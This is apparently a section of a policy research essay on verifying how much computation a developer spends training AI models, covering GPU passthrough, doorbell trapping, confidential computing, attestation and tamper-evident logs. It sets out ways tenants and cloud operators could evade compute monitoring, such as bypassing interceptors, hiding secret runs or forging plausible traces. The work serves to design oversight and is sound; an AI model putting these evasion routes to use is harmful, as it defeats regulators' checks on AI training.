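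Logging can add little overhead under mediated passthrough. Belkhiri and Dagenais measured an average slowdown of about 1 percent across six benchmarks, with a maximum of 2.3 percent. They used the graphics unit of a laptop processor, so their result is weak evidence about the overhead in a training cluster. Sharing the chip slowed work much more than logging did. One benchmark took 59 seconds when a second, idle virtual machine was present and 27 seconds after the researchers shut it down, because GVT-g did not let one guest use another's idle time.

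Bare-metal rental removes the hypervisor. The customer installs an operating system with full control of the server, while the provider keeps the power supply, the network switches and the billing records. The provider therefore has no privileged layer on the server in which to put a proxy. Some providers isolate customers with a separate processor on the network card. That processor could inspect network traffic, but kernel launches go from the host processor to the GPU without passing through the card.

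There is little public evidence about which method providers use for their largest clusters. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that passthrough was widespread because production hypervisors offered no alternative for GPU computing. In 2024, Belkhiri and Dagenais named Google Cloud as a user of passthrough. Oracle and CoreWeave have advertised bare-metal GPU servers. These sources don't establish how a particular cluster rented in 2025 or 2026 works, and a provider may offer several methods. A regulator would have to ask each provider about each type of machine, because the method determines whether the provider could add interception to its existing service or would have to redesign it.

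### Data that never passes through the host

Like launches, data transfers between chips can bypass the host. Chips exchange data constantly during a large training run, much of it over routes that the host processor does not handle.

Within a server, Nvidia's NVLink lets a kernel on one GPU read and write another GPU's memory with ordinary memory instructions. If the program requests a transfer through NCCL, a device proxy can record the request even though the data never reaches the host. But if a custom kernel transfers the data itself, the record contains only the kernel's launch and the earlier calls that gave the GPUs access to each other's memory.

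When data is sent between servers, a network card can read it directly from the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* explains that a device reads and writes another device's memory in the same way as main memory. The program no longer has to copy the data to the host first, so those copy calls disappear from the record of intercepted calls. The host processor may still write the network request, with the transfer's size and destination, but it can place the request in the card's queue without involving the operating system or the hypervisor.

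Newer software removes the host from that step too. In GPU-initiated communication, GPU threads write the network request and ring the network card's doorbell. *SigmaTrace* notes that one kernel can issue hundreds of these operations, which look like any other memory instructions in the kernel. NCCL now supports this method, and developers use it for mixture-of-experts models, where GPUs must quickly send each token to the right experts. A verifier therefore could not treat GPU-initiated communication as a sign of evasion.

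With all of these routes, the call record still includes the arithmetic, because the host launches the kernels that perform it (except when a kernel starts more work itself). But the record loses evidence of which chips worked together. The verifier could no longer use communication calls to check the declared groups of 8 and 128 chips, for example, or keep a reliable tally of the operations that could have influenced a model. The provider can still measure traffic between servers at its switches, even on encrypted links, but traffic between GPUs in the same server may never reach those switches.

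*SigmaTrace* recovers the missing requests with a substitute doorbell. When a program sets up GPU-initiated communication, the tool gives the GPU an ordinary page of host memory in place of the network card's register. A thread on the host watches this page, reads the request the GPU prepared, then rings the real doorbell. According to the paper, this adds a fraction of the overhead of binary instrumentation, which inserts tracing code into the compiled kernels. Tracing only the communication that starts on the host added 1.3 percent overhead to a standard NCCL operation on 128 GPUs.

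The tool runs inside the tenant's process, so a dishonest tenant could remove it. A device proxy could use the same technique more safely if it controlled the setup of both the GPU and the network card. *Obaleth* (2026), which describes a communication system for GPUs, also has a mode in which a host thread rings the doorbell for the GPU. On 128 GPUs, an exchange of very small messages took 45.0 microseconds when the queues shared one doorbell and 24.5 when each had its own, but separate doorbells made exchanges of some medium-sized messages 6 to 14 percent slower. Both setups forward the doorbell, so these results do not measure the delay added by forwarding itself, but they suggest that a careless design could slow communication substantially.

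### Chips that the provider designs

Google designs its own TPUs, and Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium. A provider that controls the chip, its firmware and its driver would not need Nvidia's cooperation to change how programs submit work. It could require all submissions to go through its own software, or build an operation counter into the chip.

Google's early cloud TPU service worked much like a device proxy. The customer's program ran in one virtual machine and sent work over the network to a separate host that the customer could not log in to. In 2021 Google introduced TPU VMs, which let customers run their software on the machine attached to the chips. This was more convenient, but it removed the separation that a verifier would want. Trainium customers likewise run Amazon's driver and libraries inside their rented machines.

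The software for these chips may make the operations easier to count. It commonly compiles a whole training step into one program, with fixed matrix dimensions, before the chip runs it. The call record would then contain few launches, each covering many operations. If the provider kept a copy of the compiled program, a verifier could count its operations once and multiply by the number of times it ran. But customers can write custom kernels for both chips, so some programs would still be hard to interpret.

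However, the chip's designer may also be the developer under scrutiny. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so it has a reason to want a low count even though it is best placed to build an accurate counter.

### Putting a proxy back in the path

The most complete remedy is to remove direct access. A regulator could require providers to put a device proxy between the tenant and the accelerators in any cluster above a certain size. In published tests on up to 32 GPUs, a proxy changed training time by only a few percent in either direction.

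The route calls take to the proxy also matters. Yu and colleagues criticize earlier systems for sending calls straight to a server process, bypassing the hypervisor. Their own system, AvA, sends calls over a channel managed by the hypervisor. Its router checks each call and can limit a guest's call rate before a process on the host executes the calls. Such a router would be a natural place to record calls, because the guest can reach the device only through it.

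AvA also reduces the work of writing a proxy by generating most of the code from the vendor's header files. A developer adds what the headers leave out, such as the size of a buffer. Yu and colleagues estimate that one developer could support the core of OpenCL, an open programming interface for accelerators, in a few days. An older system, GVirtuS, took 25,000 lines of code and many person-years. However, CUDA is much larger than the core of OpenCL, and a proxy for training would also have to manage the network cards, or the record would omit GPU-initiated communication.

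Providers of bare-metal servers would probably resist the most, because they would have to add a layer between the customer and the hardware, and they sell their servers partly on not having one. Their customers would worry about speed and about exposing their model designs. Nvidia might object too, because a mandatory proxy would require it either to keep its interface stable or to help others follow its changes. Yu and colleagues argue that competition gives accelerator makers strong incentives to use proprietary protocols to fuse the layers of their software.

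### Trapping the doorbell

The hypervisor could instead leave the guest's driver in place and intercept its writes to the device. Trapping every access to the device's registers and memory would be impractical because, according to Yu and colleagues, it reduces performance by orders of magnitude. Trapping only accesses to the doorbell would add much less overhead.

*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams* demonstrates this on a server with an Nvidia A40 GPU and no hypervisor. A program can ring the doorbell without the operating system, but it must first have Nvidia's kernel driver map the register. The researchers modified that driver to set a watchpoint, a processor feature that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address. Each doorbell write goes to a substitute page and stops the program. The modified driver reads the new commands while nothing can change them,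 then passes the write on to the real register. The researchers measured performance only with the unmodified driver, so they give no figure for how much interception slows the program.

A hypervisor could get a similar effect by denying the guest permission to write to the doorbell's page. It would then have to find the commands, because the write contains only a channel number. The modified driver looked up the channel in its own records, but under passthrough those records are in the guest, where the tenant can alter them.

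Counting doorbell writes would not be enough to measure the work sent to the device. Nvidia's manual allows a program to ring the doorbell for a channel that has no new work, which would inflate the count. The count could also understate the work, because CUDA 13.0 can launch a graph of 2,000 kernels with a single write. The commands for that launch took only 2,216 bytes, or about 1.1 bytes per kernel, compared with 45,476 bytes in CUDA 11.8. The descriptions of the kernels must therefore have been mostly in memory already, and the hypervisor would have to record them when the program uploaded them.

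The best measurements of how much trapping slows programs are from 2014. Menychtas and colleagues blocked programs' access to the registers of an Nvidia GTX 670, so every submission caused a fault that the operating system had to handle. Three programs whose requests averaged 119 to 202 microseconds ran 30 to 40 percent slower. The overhead was low for a matrix multiplication program with requests of 637 microseconds.

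Large multiplications in training can take longer than that, but training also includes many short kernels. If trapping and decoding a submission took 10 microseconds, the host processor would spend 0.55 percent of its time on this work at 550 submissions per second, and 35 percent at 35,000 per second, which is roughly the rate of calls in Wang and colleagues' Stable Diffusion profile. Graphs would reduce the number of traps but leave more to decode after each one.

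Menychtas and colleagues reduced the overhead by trapping requests only some of the time. One of their schedulers intercepts requests for up to 5 milliseconds, then gives programs direct access for five times as long. Its overhead was at most 5 percent for programs running alone. The researchers wanted to share GPU time fairly, even among uncooperative programs, and sampling each program's requests is enough for that.

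A verifier could use the same method for spot checks, but a hostile tenant might detect them. A direct submission took about 305 processor cycles on the test machine, whereas a trap can take thousands. The tenant could time its own submissions and hold back secret work whenever they became slow.

A trap on the host processor also misses work submitted from outside that processor. The Linux documentation says that on AMD's GPUs, another queue or device can update a queue's index, and the GPU can submit work to itself. The hypervisor would need to block these routes, though honest programs may use some of them for speed. It would also need the vendor's help, since Menychtas and colleagues concede that systems based on reverse engineering cannot reach production quality.

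### A driver that the provider controls

If customers rent containers instead of virtual machines, the provider runs the operating system and the part of the driver that runs inside it. gVisor's nvproxy works at this level but misses ordinary launches, because the program still has access to the doorbell. Recording those launches would require the driver to block that access and accept work only through system calls.

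AMD's driver has a "kernel queues only" setting that makes programs submit work through the driver instead of writing it to their own queues. But it might not cover training programs. The Linux documentation compares the newer user queues to those of KFD, AMD's driver for computing, which suggests that software using KFD already submits work directly.

Menychtas and colleagues compared an Nvidia driver that allowed direct submission with an AMD driver that entered the operating system for every request. For requests of 10 to 100 microseconds, direct submission gave 8 to 35 percent more throughput, and 48 to 170 percent more when the AMD driver had substantial work to do on each request. Because the GPUs came from different makers and are now very old, these figures are only a rough guide to the slowdown from entering the operating system. They mainly show that the slowdown is greatest for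 short kernels.

This remedy does not work for bare metal or ordinary passthrough, because the tenant installs the driver in those setups. To use it, providers would have to move large customers to containers on provider-managed machines. Customers who need a particular driver version would object, and Nvidia would have to build and maintain a slower path that few of its customers want.

### Falling back on chip-hours

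The provider has billing records under every access method, so it can always calculate the most computation a customer's chips could have done. This calculation costs almost nothing and does not slow the customer's program, but it gives only a loose upper bound, as the Llama 3.1 example showed.

A loose ceiling is still useful for deciding who needs closer monitoring. At the H100's dense 8-bit peak of $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, reaching California's threshold takes at least

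$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{7} \text{ chip-hours}$$

That is about 6,500 H100s running continuously for 90 days. A customer who has used fewer chip-hours cannot have crossed the threshold with those chips alone. The European threshold is equivalent to about 650 chips over the same period. A developer could still stay below these figures at each provider by splitting its training among several, unless the providers pooled their records.

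A regulator could therefore exempt most customers and require a device proxy only for those who use enough chip-hours to make a violation possible. This would make the rule much cheaper, but the rule would then apply mainly to frontier developers. They have the most to lose from a slower cluster or an exposed model design, and they spend enough to influence how a provider builds its machines. Some also own their data centers, so they would be installing the proxy meant to monitor them.

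## When memory and traffic are encrypted

Passthrough hides launches from the hypervisor, but an operator could still trap doorbell writes and read the waiting commands in the guest's memory. Confidential computing removes that option by using features of the processor and the accelerator to encrypt the guest's memory and its traffic with the accelerator, so that whoever runs the machine cannot read them. Developers want this protection because an employee of the cloud provider, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, could otherwise copy a model's weights.

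### How a guest and a GPU set up a protected channel

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can each create a confidential virtual machine, a guest whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100, but it has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design by modifying the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver and watching what they did. They passed one physical H100 through to a confidential virtual machine, which then prepared the GPU in four steps:

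1. Security processors on the GPU check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The driver in the guest and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU turns on a firewall that blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its registers. When the researchers read about 4.2 million register locations from the host, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code.
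4. Software in the guest asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and checks it. The user can then declare the GPU ready for work.

The GPU still cannot read the guest's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer, a shared region that the host can also read. The sender encrypts the data before placing it there. The receiver copies it out, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it. The data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the chip has to compute with it.

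How kernel launches reach the GPU is less certain. CUDA's libraries are closed, so Gu and colleagues could only infer that a kernel's code, arguments and launch settings must be encrypted on the way to the chip. On their H100, they saw no sign that the guest operating system took part in launches. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They concluded that every launch goes through an encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor, which they traced to a system call. The difference could come from the chips or the driver versions. It matters for logging launches inside the guest, since a system call is a convenient place to record them. It makes little difference to the hypervisor, because the contents are encrypted in both accounts.

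### What the hypervisor can still observe

Encryption defeats the methods that worked under ordinary passthrough. A hypervisor that traps a doorbell write would get only encrypted commands. A device proxy outside the guest could execute calls only if the guest sent them in a form the proxy could read, which would give up the protection of encryption. Nvidia intended this, since its design treats the hypervisor as a possible attacker.

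The operator still has records of chip-hours and can measure power and network traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged, or lowered it slightly when the GPU spent more time waiting. Existing methods of estimating work from power draw might therefore need little adjustment.

Some information also leaks through the staging buffers. Gu and colleagues found that messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor have unencrypted headers, which include sequence numbers and message lengths that could reveal some types of command. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

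These leaks would help little in counting operations. The messages the researchers decoded manage the GPU's resources, and a large multiplication needs no new transfer if its matrices are already in GPU memory. If launches on the B200 use the same kind of message queue, the host could perhaps count them from the sequence numbers, but it would not learn how much arithmetic each launch contained. A verifier also should not rely on flaws that Nvidia has good reason to fix. Gu and colleagues have reported their findings to the company and recommend encrypting the headers and disguising the timing.

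Encryption that hides a developer's weights from a cloud provider also hides the developer's accelerator calls from any verifier who depends on that provider. Plans that rely on cloud providers to check their customers therefore conflict with this use of encryption.

A regulator could try to avoid the conflict by banning confidential mode on large clusters. The ban would be technically simple, because the operator chooses the mode when it configures the GPU and starts the guest. But it would expose the most valuable models to the provider's staff and to anyone who broke into the hypervisor. A better solution would let the verifier learn the amount of computation without giving the provider access to the model.

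### What attestation proves

Proposals of this kind rely on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it started. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on proving properties of AI models, describes how this begins on Intel's processors. When the hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine, a trusted module computes a hash of its initial contents, called a measurement, which changes if the contents change. A verifier can later send a random number and receive a signed report containing both the number and the measurement. The random number prevents someone from reusing an old report.

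The GPU signs a separate report with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip. The verifier follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia therefore vouches for the chip's identity and decides which firmware counts as correct.

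A valid pair of reports shows that genuine chips started particular software. Someone still has to establish that the software is trustworthy by reviewing the source code and confirming that it produces the measured program. The reports also don't cover what happens after launch, so an attacker who later takes control of the guest's operating system can replace libraries or change settings without altering the launch measurement.

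Governance papers suggest several ways to use attestation and signed measurements to report computation. Three of them place trust differently:

| Approach | The verifier must trust | The tenant must trust | Attestation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor inside the guest | Both chip makers and the reviewers of the guest's software | The interceptor's authors not to leak the model's design | Whether the interceptor stayed intact, and what other guests did |
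| Signed counters on the accelerator | The accelerator's maker | The maker to disclose only the counts | Which model the operations trained |
| Tenant's report of agreed totals | Both chip makers and the source of the underlying data | The reporting program to release only the totals | Whether the data included all the work |

### An interceptor inside the guest

The interceptor could run inside the confidential virtual machine, where calls are still readable. A confidential virtual machine is one kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area for running software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes something similar for services that run finished models. The service's software would have to record the computing resources used for each request and regularly add a summary to a log that reveals tampering. An auditor would review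 the software once, then use attestation to check that each machine had started the reviewed version.

Training is harder to verify than a service that can run the same software for weeks, because a training team changes its code constantly and the auditor must approve a new hash for every change to measured code. The measured part could instead contain only the operating system, the GPU driver and the interceptor. The tenant would load its training code afterwards, without administrator rights, and the driver would accept launches only from the interceptor. Otherwise the tenant could bypass the interceptor, just as a container can bypass HAMi's hook.

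Small omissions from the measurement could undo all of this. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to cover environment variables, including LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load a hook. A tenant who could change LD_PRELOAD after the measurement might switch off the record while the attestation report still looked correct.

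Designers of private AI services reduce such risks by removing whatever the guest doesn't need, such as command shells and software installers. Tinfoil, a company that offers such services, adds a small program that runs first, enforces a measured configuration file and fetches the GPUs' attestation reports. These precautions suit a fixed service better than a research team that wants to log in and debug a failing run.

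Confidential mode also removes some of the interceptor's tools. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia disables kernel profiling in this mode and restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, because both could leak protected information. The usual CUDA timing markers can return negative durations. To limit hidden work by measuring each kernel's running time, an interceptor would need another clock. The researchers used a timer register on the GPU or measured total throughput instead.

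A safer arrangement might put the device proxy in its own confidential virtual machine, with exclusive access to the GPUs. The tenant's guest would send calls to the proxy over an encrypted connection. The tenant could then fully control its own guest without being able to alter the proxy, and the proxy's software could stay the same for months. This arrangement would add a second round of encryption to every forwarded call. It is inferred from how the parts work and is not a tested design.

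With either arrangement, the hypervisor could start another confidential virtual machine with no interceptor. The two guests cannot inspect each other, so an honest report from one would not reveal the other. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, that diverts 1 percent of its capacity to a secret run. The time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would be

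$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

An honest operator could prevent this without reading the guest's memory. It knows which guest holds each GPU, and it could refuse to assign large numbers of GPUs to a guest that lacks an approved measurement. If the operator is dishonest, the verifier needs another way to account for every chip.

Older GPUs have no confidential mode, but an enclave on the host processor might still supervise them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes such a system for training under differential privacy, a method that limits what a model reveals about any one person's data. The enclave keeps the model and the training record, while an untrusted GPU does the heavy calculations. The enclave recomputes a random sample of these calculations to check the GPU's answers. This check could expose false results, but a GPU that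 did secret work would still pass if it also returned the right answers.

### Signed counters on the device

The accelerator could instead count its own operations and sign the total. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that generates its own key pair, shares the public key in advance and signs its measurements with the private key. The verifier would not have to review any software in the guest. The total would also include a second guest's work, as long as the counter covered all the work on the chip.

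Current chips do not provide a protected count of the work they do. Users can reset the existing performance counters, and the H100's attestation report contains 64 records with fingerprints of its firmware and configuration, but no tally of work. The chip's maker would have to add a protected counter. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that an auditor may learn little from one chip's report about a run on thousands of chips, so the chips would need a way to combine their reports.

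### A report limited to agreed totals

A tenant might accept interception more readily if the full call record never left its guest. An attested program could add up the operations and release only the total, or only whether the total was below a legal threshold. Ansari lists this as a possible use of trusted hardware, since a developer could prove that it stayed below a threshold without revealing its architecture, data or weights. Ansari thinks the method still needs research and development before regulators could use it on accelerators.

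If some of the calls are missing, the program's total will be wrong even if it adds correctly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests checking for omissions by requiring a signed receipt for every workload in a data center. The receipts would have to add up to the data center's full capacity, and a trusted processor attached to the hardware would confirm when chips were idle or offline.

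The receipts would have to account for lost time as well as completed operations, because the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B did only about a third of the work they could have done at peak speed.

### Overheads for training

The most relevant measurements for current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid, who trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on one server with eight B200s. Confidential mode added about 10 to 13 percent overhead in 16-bit training. They attribute all of that overhead to encrypted communication between the GPUs, as the arithmetic ran at almost full speed. If the same overhead applied to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, it would add at least 3 million more.

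Confidential mode also slowed kernel launches. Submitting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 on one GPU, and about 31 with all eight GPUs in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long, but only 4 percent longer when the researchers put the whole step in one CUDA graph. Customers who use confidential mode therefore have a strong reason to use graphs, so an interceptor would have to handle them.

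Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology looks affordable. Their comparisons were careful, though, using the same server and disks with confidential mode on and off. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

Earlier results were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long per iteration on average as unprotected training, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs had to combine their weight changes in every iteration. They passed pieces of these changes around a ring, which takes $2(n-1)$ steps with $n$ GPUs, and each step required encryption and decryption. Sending larger batches of weight changes less often reduced the GPT-2-XL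 slowdown to 3.03 times.

The gap between the two studies' results shows that the overhead depends heavily on how the GPUs communicate. It does not measure the improvement from one generation of GPUs to the next, because the studies used different hardware, models and software.

### Reach across many chips

Nvidia's first software for the H100 let a confidential virtual machine use only one GPU. A later mode supports several GPUs but, according to Gu and colleagues, leaves the traffic between them unencrypted for speed. The B200 encrypts that traffic, and the training results above show that the protection works across the eight GPUs of one server.

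A frontier run such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 GPUs, would need 2,048 eight-GPU servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure communication between servers, which they expect to be harder in confidential mode, so their overhead figure of 10 to 13 percent may be too low for a large cluster.

The staging buffer is part of the difficulty. Trusted I/O, a newer approach, would let an approved device read the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted connection. Gu and colleagues report that the H100 and B200 generations both still depended on staging buffers as of Nvidia's version 590 driver. Linux received initial support for the encrypted connection in February 2026, with more to follow.

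Support also varies by cloud provider. Lee and colleagues say Microsoft's Azure offers confidential virtual machines with protected Nvidia GPUs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern the use of finished models, finds that Google and Amazon sell confidential computing on general processors but do not extend it to requests to their main AI model services.

### The argument over trusted hardware

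Baker and colleagues write that security features on the chip offer the greatest transparency, because other methods have to infer the chip's activity from outside. They also outline how a chip that runs only approved firmware might be made to produce a certificate for every workload, so that an operator could not choose which workloads to report. In a small practical trial of trusted hardware, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

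Gloria Z also argues that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already have a commercial reason to fix security flaws and make their software easier to inspect. They have built private AI services on trusted hardware, and their customers' devices check attestation reports before sending data. An auditor could reuse much of this process.

Gloria Z wrote the essay during a fellowship at MIRI, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, but its views are not necessarily MIRI's. The essay's main objection is that outsiders cannot inspect how a chip was designed and made. Whoever controls the vendor's signing keys could, in principle, produce a valid attestation report for software that never ran. Under a treaty between rival states, one side might have to trust a company based in the other's territory. Gloria Z still thinks most of the security problems can be fixed, and recommends open chip designs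 and spreading trust across keys held by several parties.

Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about the chips developers use now. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. New firmware can fix some flaws but usually not those in the silicon, and replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate monitoring devices, which a verifier could vet without redesigning the accelerator.

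Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted hardware. Vendors do not promise that the technology will stop sophisticated physical attacks, a position reflected in the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe. This limitation matters less in a rented data center, where the tenant never touches the machines and an honest operator can guard them. An attested interceptor could be useful there even with today's imperfect chips, provided the operator also accounts for every GPU. A developer that owns its data center has unlimited time alone with the hardware and controls which guests run on it, so the same attestation report would be much weaker evidence.

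## Protecting the record from tenants and operators

Even a device proxy that intercepts every call produces a log that someone could falsify. A call record is good evidence of training compute only if it meets four conditions:

- It contains every call that started work on the accelerators.
- It attributes each call to the right tenant.
- Nobody has added, changed or deleted entries.
- The accelerators really executed the calls it lists.

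A tenant has to break one of these four conditions from inside the guest, but an operator can break all of them because it controls the machine that writes the record.

### Tenants who share a chip

The weakest form of sharing relies on software inside the tenant's own process, such as HAMi's hook. According to VG and PS, the hook keeps its usage records in memory shared by several processes and uses a lock to prevent conflicting updates. The tenant's code generally has the same permissions as the hook, so it could change these records. VG and PS define 56 measurements for comparing sharing systems, including whether one container can read another's memory, but none tests whether a tenant can falsify its own usage records.

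The hook also intercepts calls to Nvidia's monitoring library, so that programs see their container's memory limit instead of the whole GPU's capacity. This is useful for ordinary customers, but it also shows verifiers that software in the container can change what a monitoring tool there reports.

Time slicing, in which processes take turns on the GPU, makes it hard to attribute work to tenants. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* states that the method isolates neither memory nor computation. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that when time slicing is on, the company's tool for exporting GPU measurements cannot match them to containers. The provider then has totals for the chip but not for each tenant.

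Dividing the chip's hours equally among the tenants could badly misstate how much each one used. The GPU gives every process the same amount of time, and a tenant can run as many processes as it likes. If tenant A runs one process and tenant B runs three, B gets 75 percent of the time, but an equal division would credit it with only 50 percent. A device proxy with a separate channel for each guest would avoid this error, because the channel identifies the sender of each call.

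Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets kernels from several processes run at the same time. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) explains that a fatal fault in one process also makes the other processes' running kernels fail, and calls the service unsuitable for sharing among multiple users. A log of launches alone would count the failed kernels as finished, so the log also needs to include whether each kernel completed.

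Nvidia's multi-instance GPU feature (MIG) gives each tenant its own processing units and memory. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that the partitions still share the connection to the host and the last-level TLB, a cache of memory-address translations. Heavy use by one tenant can therefore slow another. This makes the time limit on hidden work less useful, since a verifier can't easily tell whether a kernel ran long because of hidden work or because of another tenant's load.

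Partitions can also leak information. In *PAGE404*, a paper accepted for a leading security conference, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. Its partitions share a driver and the counters that track which memory the GPU uses often. By observing their effects, a program in one partition could identify with 94 percent accuracy which of ten GPU programs a neighbor was running. It could also estimate how many tokens a neighbor's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leaked information was coarse.

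These results concern confidentiality and do not show that a tenant can change a record or shift its work to someone else's account. The researchers also used the weakness to send data secretly between partitions, which a developer might try to do to hide that two accounts belong to one training run. But their fastest channel carried 15,500 bits per second, with about 5 percent errors, so sending the weights of Llama 3.1 405B once would take 13 years.

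### Flaws that expose the host

A tenant who gains control of the host can do much more damage to the record. Several known flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, create this risk.

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists an isolation flaw that could give untrusted code read and write access to host devices. A tenant with that access might bypass the interception layer when using an accelerator, leaving the record incomplete. The flaw exists only in a non-default configuration, and an assessment in the entry found no known exploitation. A separate entry in GCVE (2025) describes a flaw that could lead to changes in a program on the host. If that program were the interceptor, its later records would be unreliable.

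Such flaws are still being found. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives another toolkit flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. An attacker could use the flaw to run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says that version 1.19.1 of the toolkit fixes it. None of these notices reports that a tenant used a flaw to hide computation, but any of the flaws could undermine a record whose design looked sound.

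An honest operator can reduce the damage by running each tenant's containers inside a separate virtual machine, so that a tenant who escapes from a container still has to break out of the virtual machine. The operator can also copy log entries to another computer as soon as the interceptor writes them. A tenant who later took over the host could falsify new entries but could not reach the copies of old ones.

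Renting each machine to only one tenant removes most of the sharing problems. No other tenant can slow that tenant's kernels or make them fail, and all the work on the machine belongs to one account. This restriction would be a small burden on frontier developers, because large training jobs already fill whole servers. But a tenant who took over the hypervisor could still falsify the record for every chip in the machine.

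### When the operator writes the record

A hypervisor log is self-reported, because whoever runs the hypervisor decides what the log contains. An operator could delete entries, switch off the interceptor, or attribute its own training to a customer.

A developer could also invent entries to cover up a secret run. Deleting all trace of the run would lower the recorded total, but the verifier also has to account for the chips' time, and thousands of chips would appear idle for months. A more convincing record would show them doing something permitted, such as answering customers' questions with a finished model.

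A detailed trace with plausible times does not prove that a job ran. MAYA, Yarlagadda and colleagues' tool for predicting training time without using GPUs, shows that an operator could produce such entries without running the job. Its emulator tracks memory closely enough to reproduce out-of-memory errors, and its simulator estimates when each operation would have run.

MAYA is a planning tool, and no one seems to have published a test of whether a verifier could tell its traces from real ones. A real log contains failures and small changes in speed that a simple simulation would lack. But an operator with logs from earlier runs could copy those irregularities, so a verifier should not rely on them to expose a forgery.

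People within the operator's organization may also have different interests. *The Greater The Power, The More Dangerous The Abuse* (Pitropakis, Lyvas and Lambrinoudakis, 2017) proposes a way to catch employees who abuse their access to a cloud. The system records guests' requests to the hypervisor and the system calls of the privileged virtual machine that manages the others. A separate audit machine compares the recorded sequences with those of known attacks and checks every two seconds that each virtual machine is still in contact.

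The paper reports no test results. The alerts go to the operator's own security staff, so the approach might help an honest company catch an employee whom a customer had bribed to delete entries, but it would not help against a company whose managers had ordered the deletion.

### Checking the software that writes the log

Measured boot can show a verifier which hypervisor a machine started. Each program in the startup sequence computes a hash of the next before running it, and a security chip signs the results. If the operator installed a version without the interceptor, its hash would not match the approved one.

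As with an attested guest, the verifier has to review the source code behind the approved hash and approve a new hash after every update. The build process must produce identical files each time so that the verifier can match the hash to the code. For Nvidia's closed components, the verifier would have to trust Nvidia's signature. After a notice like the one from July 2026, the operator would want to install the fix within days. If the review were slow, the operator would have to either keep running a vulnerable machine or install the fix before the verifier approved it.

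Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mainly through software, for instance by modifying firmware where the startup checks are weak, and thinks current techniques can prevent such attacks. Measured boot is therefore a reasonable defense against a company that wants to avoid reporting duties. But it does not rule out changes to a running hypervisor, and it gives no information about machines the operator never declared.

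Random inspections could catch some of this. Take a data center with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. Reaching the European threshold in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s at 40 percent utilization, or 3.25 percent of the servers. If inspectors examined 100 servers at random, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0325)^{100} \approx 96\%$$

The calculation assumes that the inspectors can recognize an altered hypervisor and that the operator has no time to remove it. The inspectors would need to get access at short notice and then check for recent restarts. They would also need a full list of servers to choose from, since a random sample cannot include a machine missing from the list.

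### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

If the operator holds the key that an interceptor uses to sign its entries, a signature proves only that the operator approved the entry. A better design keeps the key in a security chip that allows its use only when the machine has started the approved hypervisor. An outsider could not then forge entries, but the operator still could if it found a flaw in the hypervisor.

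Chaining makes later changes visible. The interceptor computes a hash $h_i$ from each new entry $e_i$ and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

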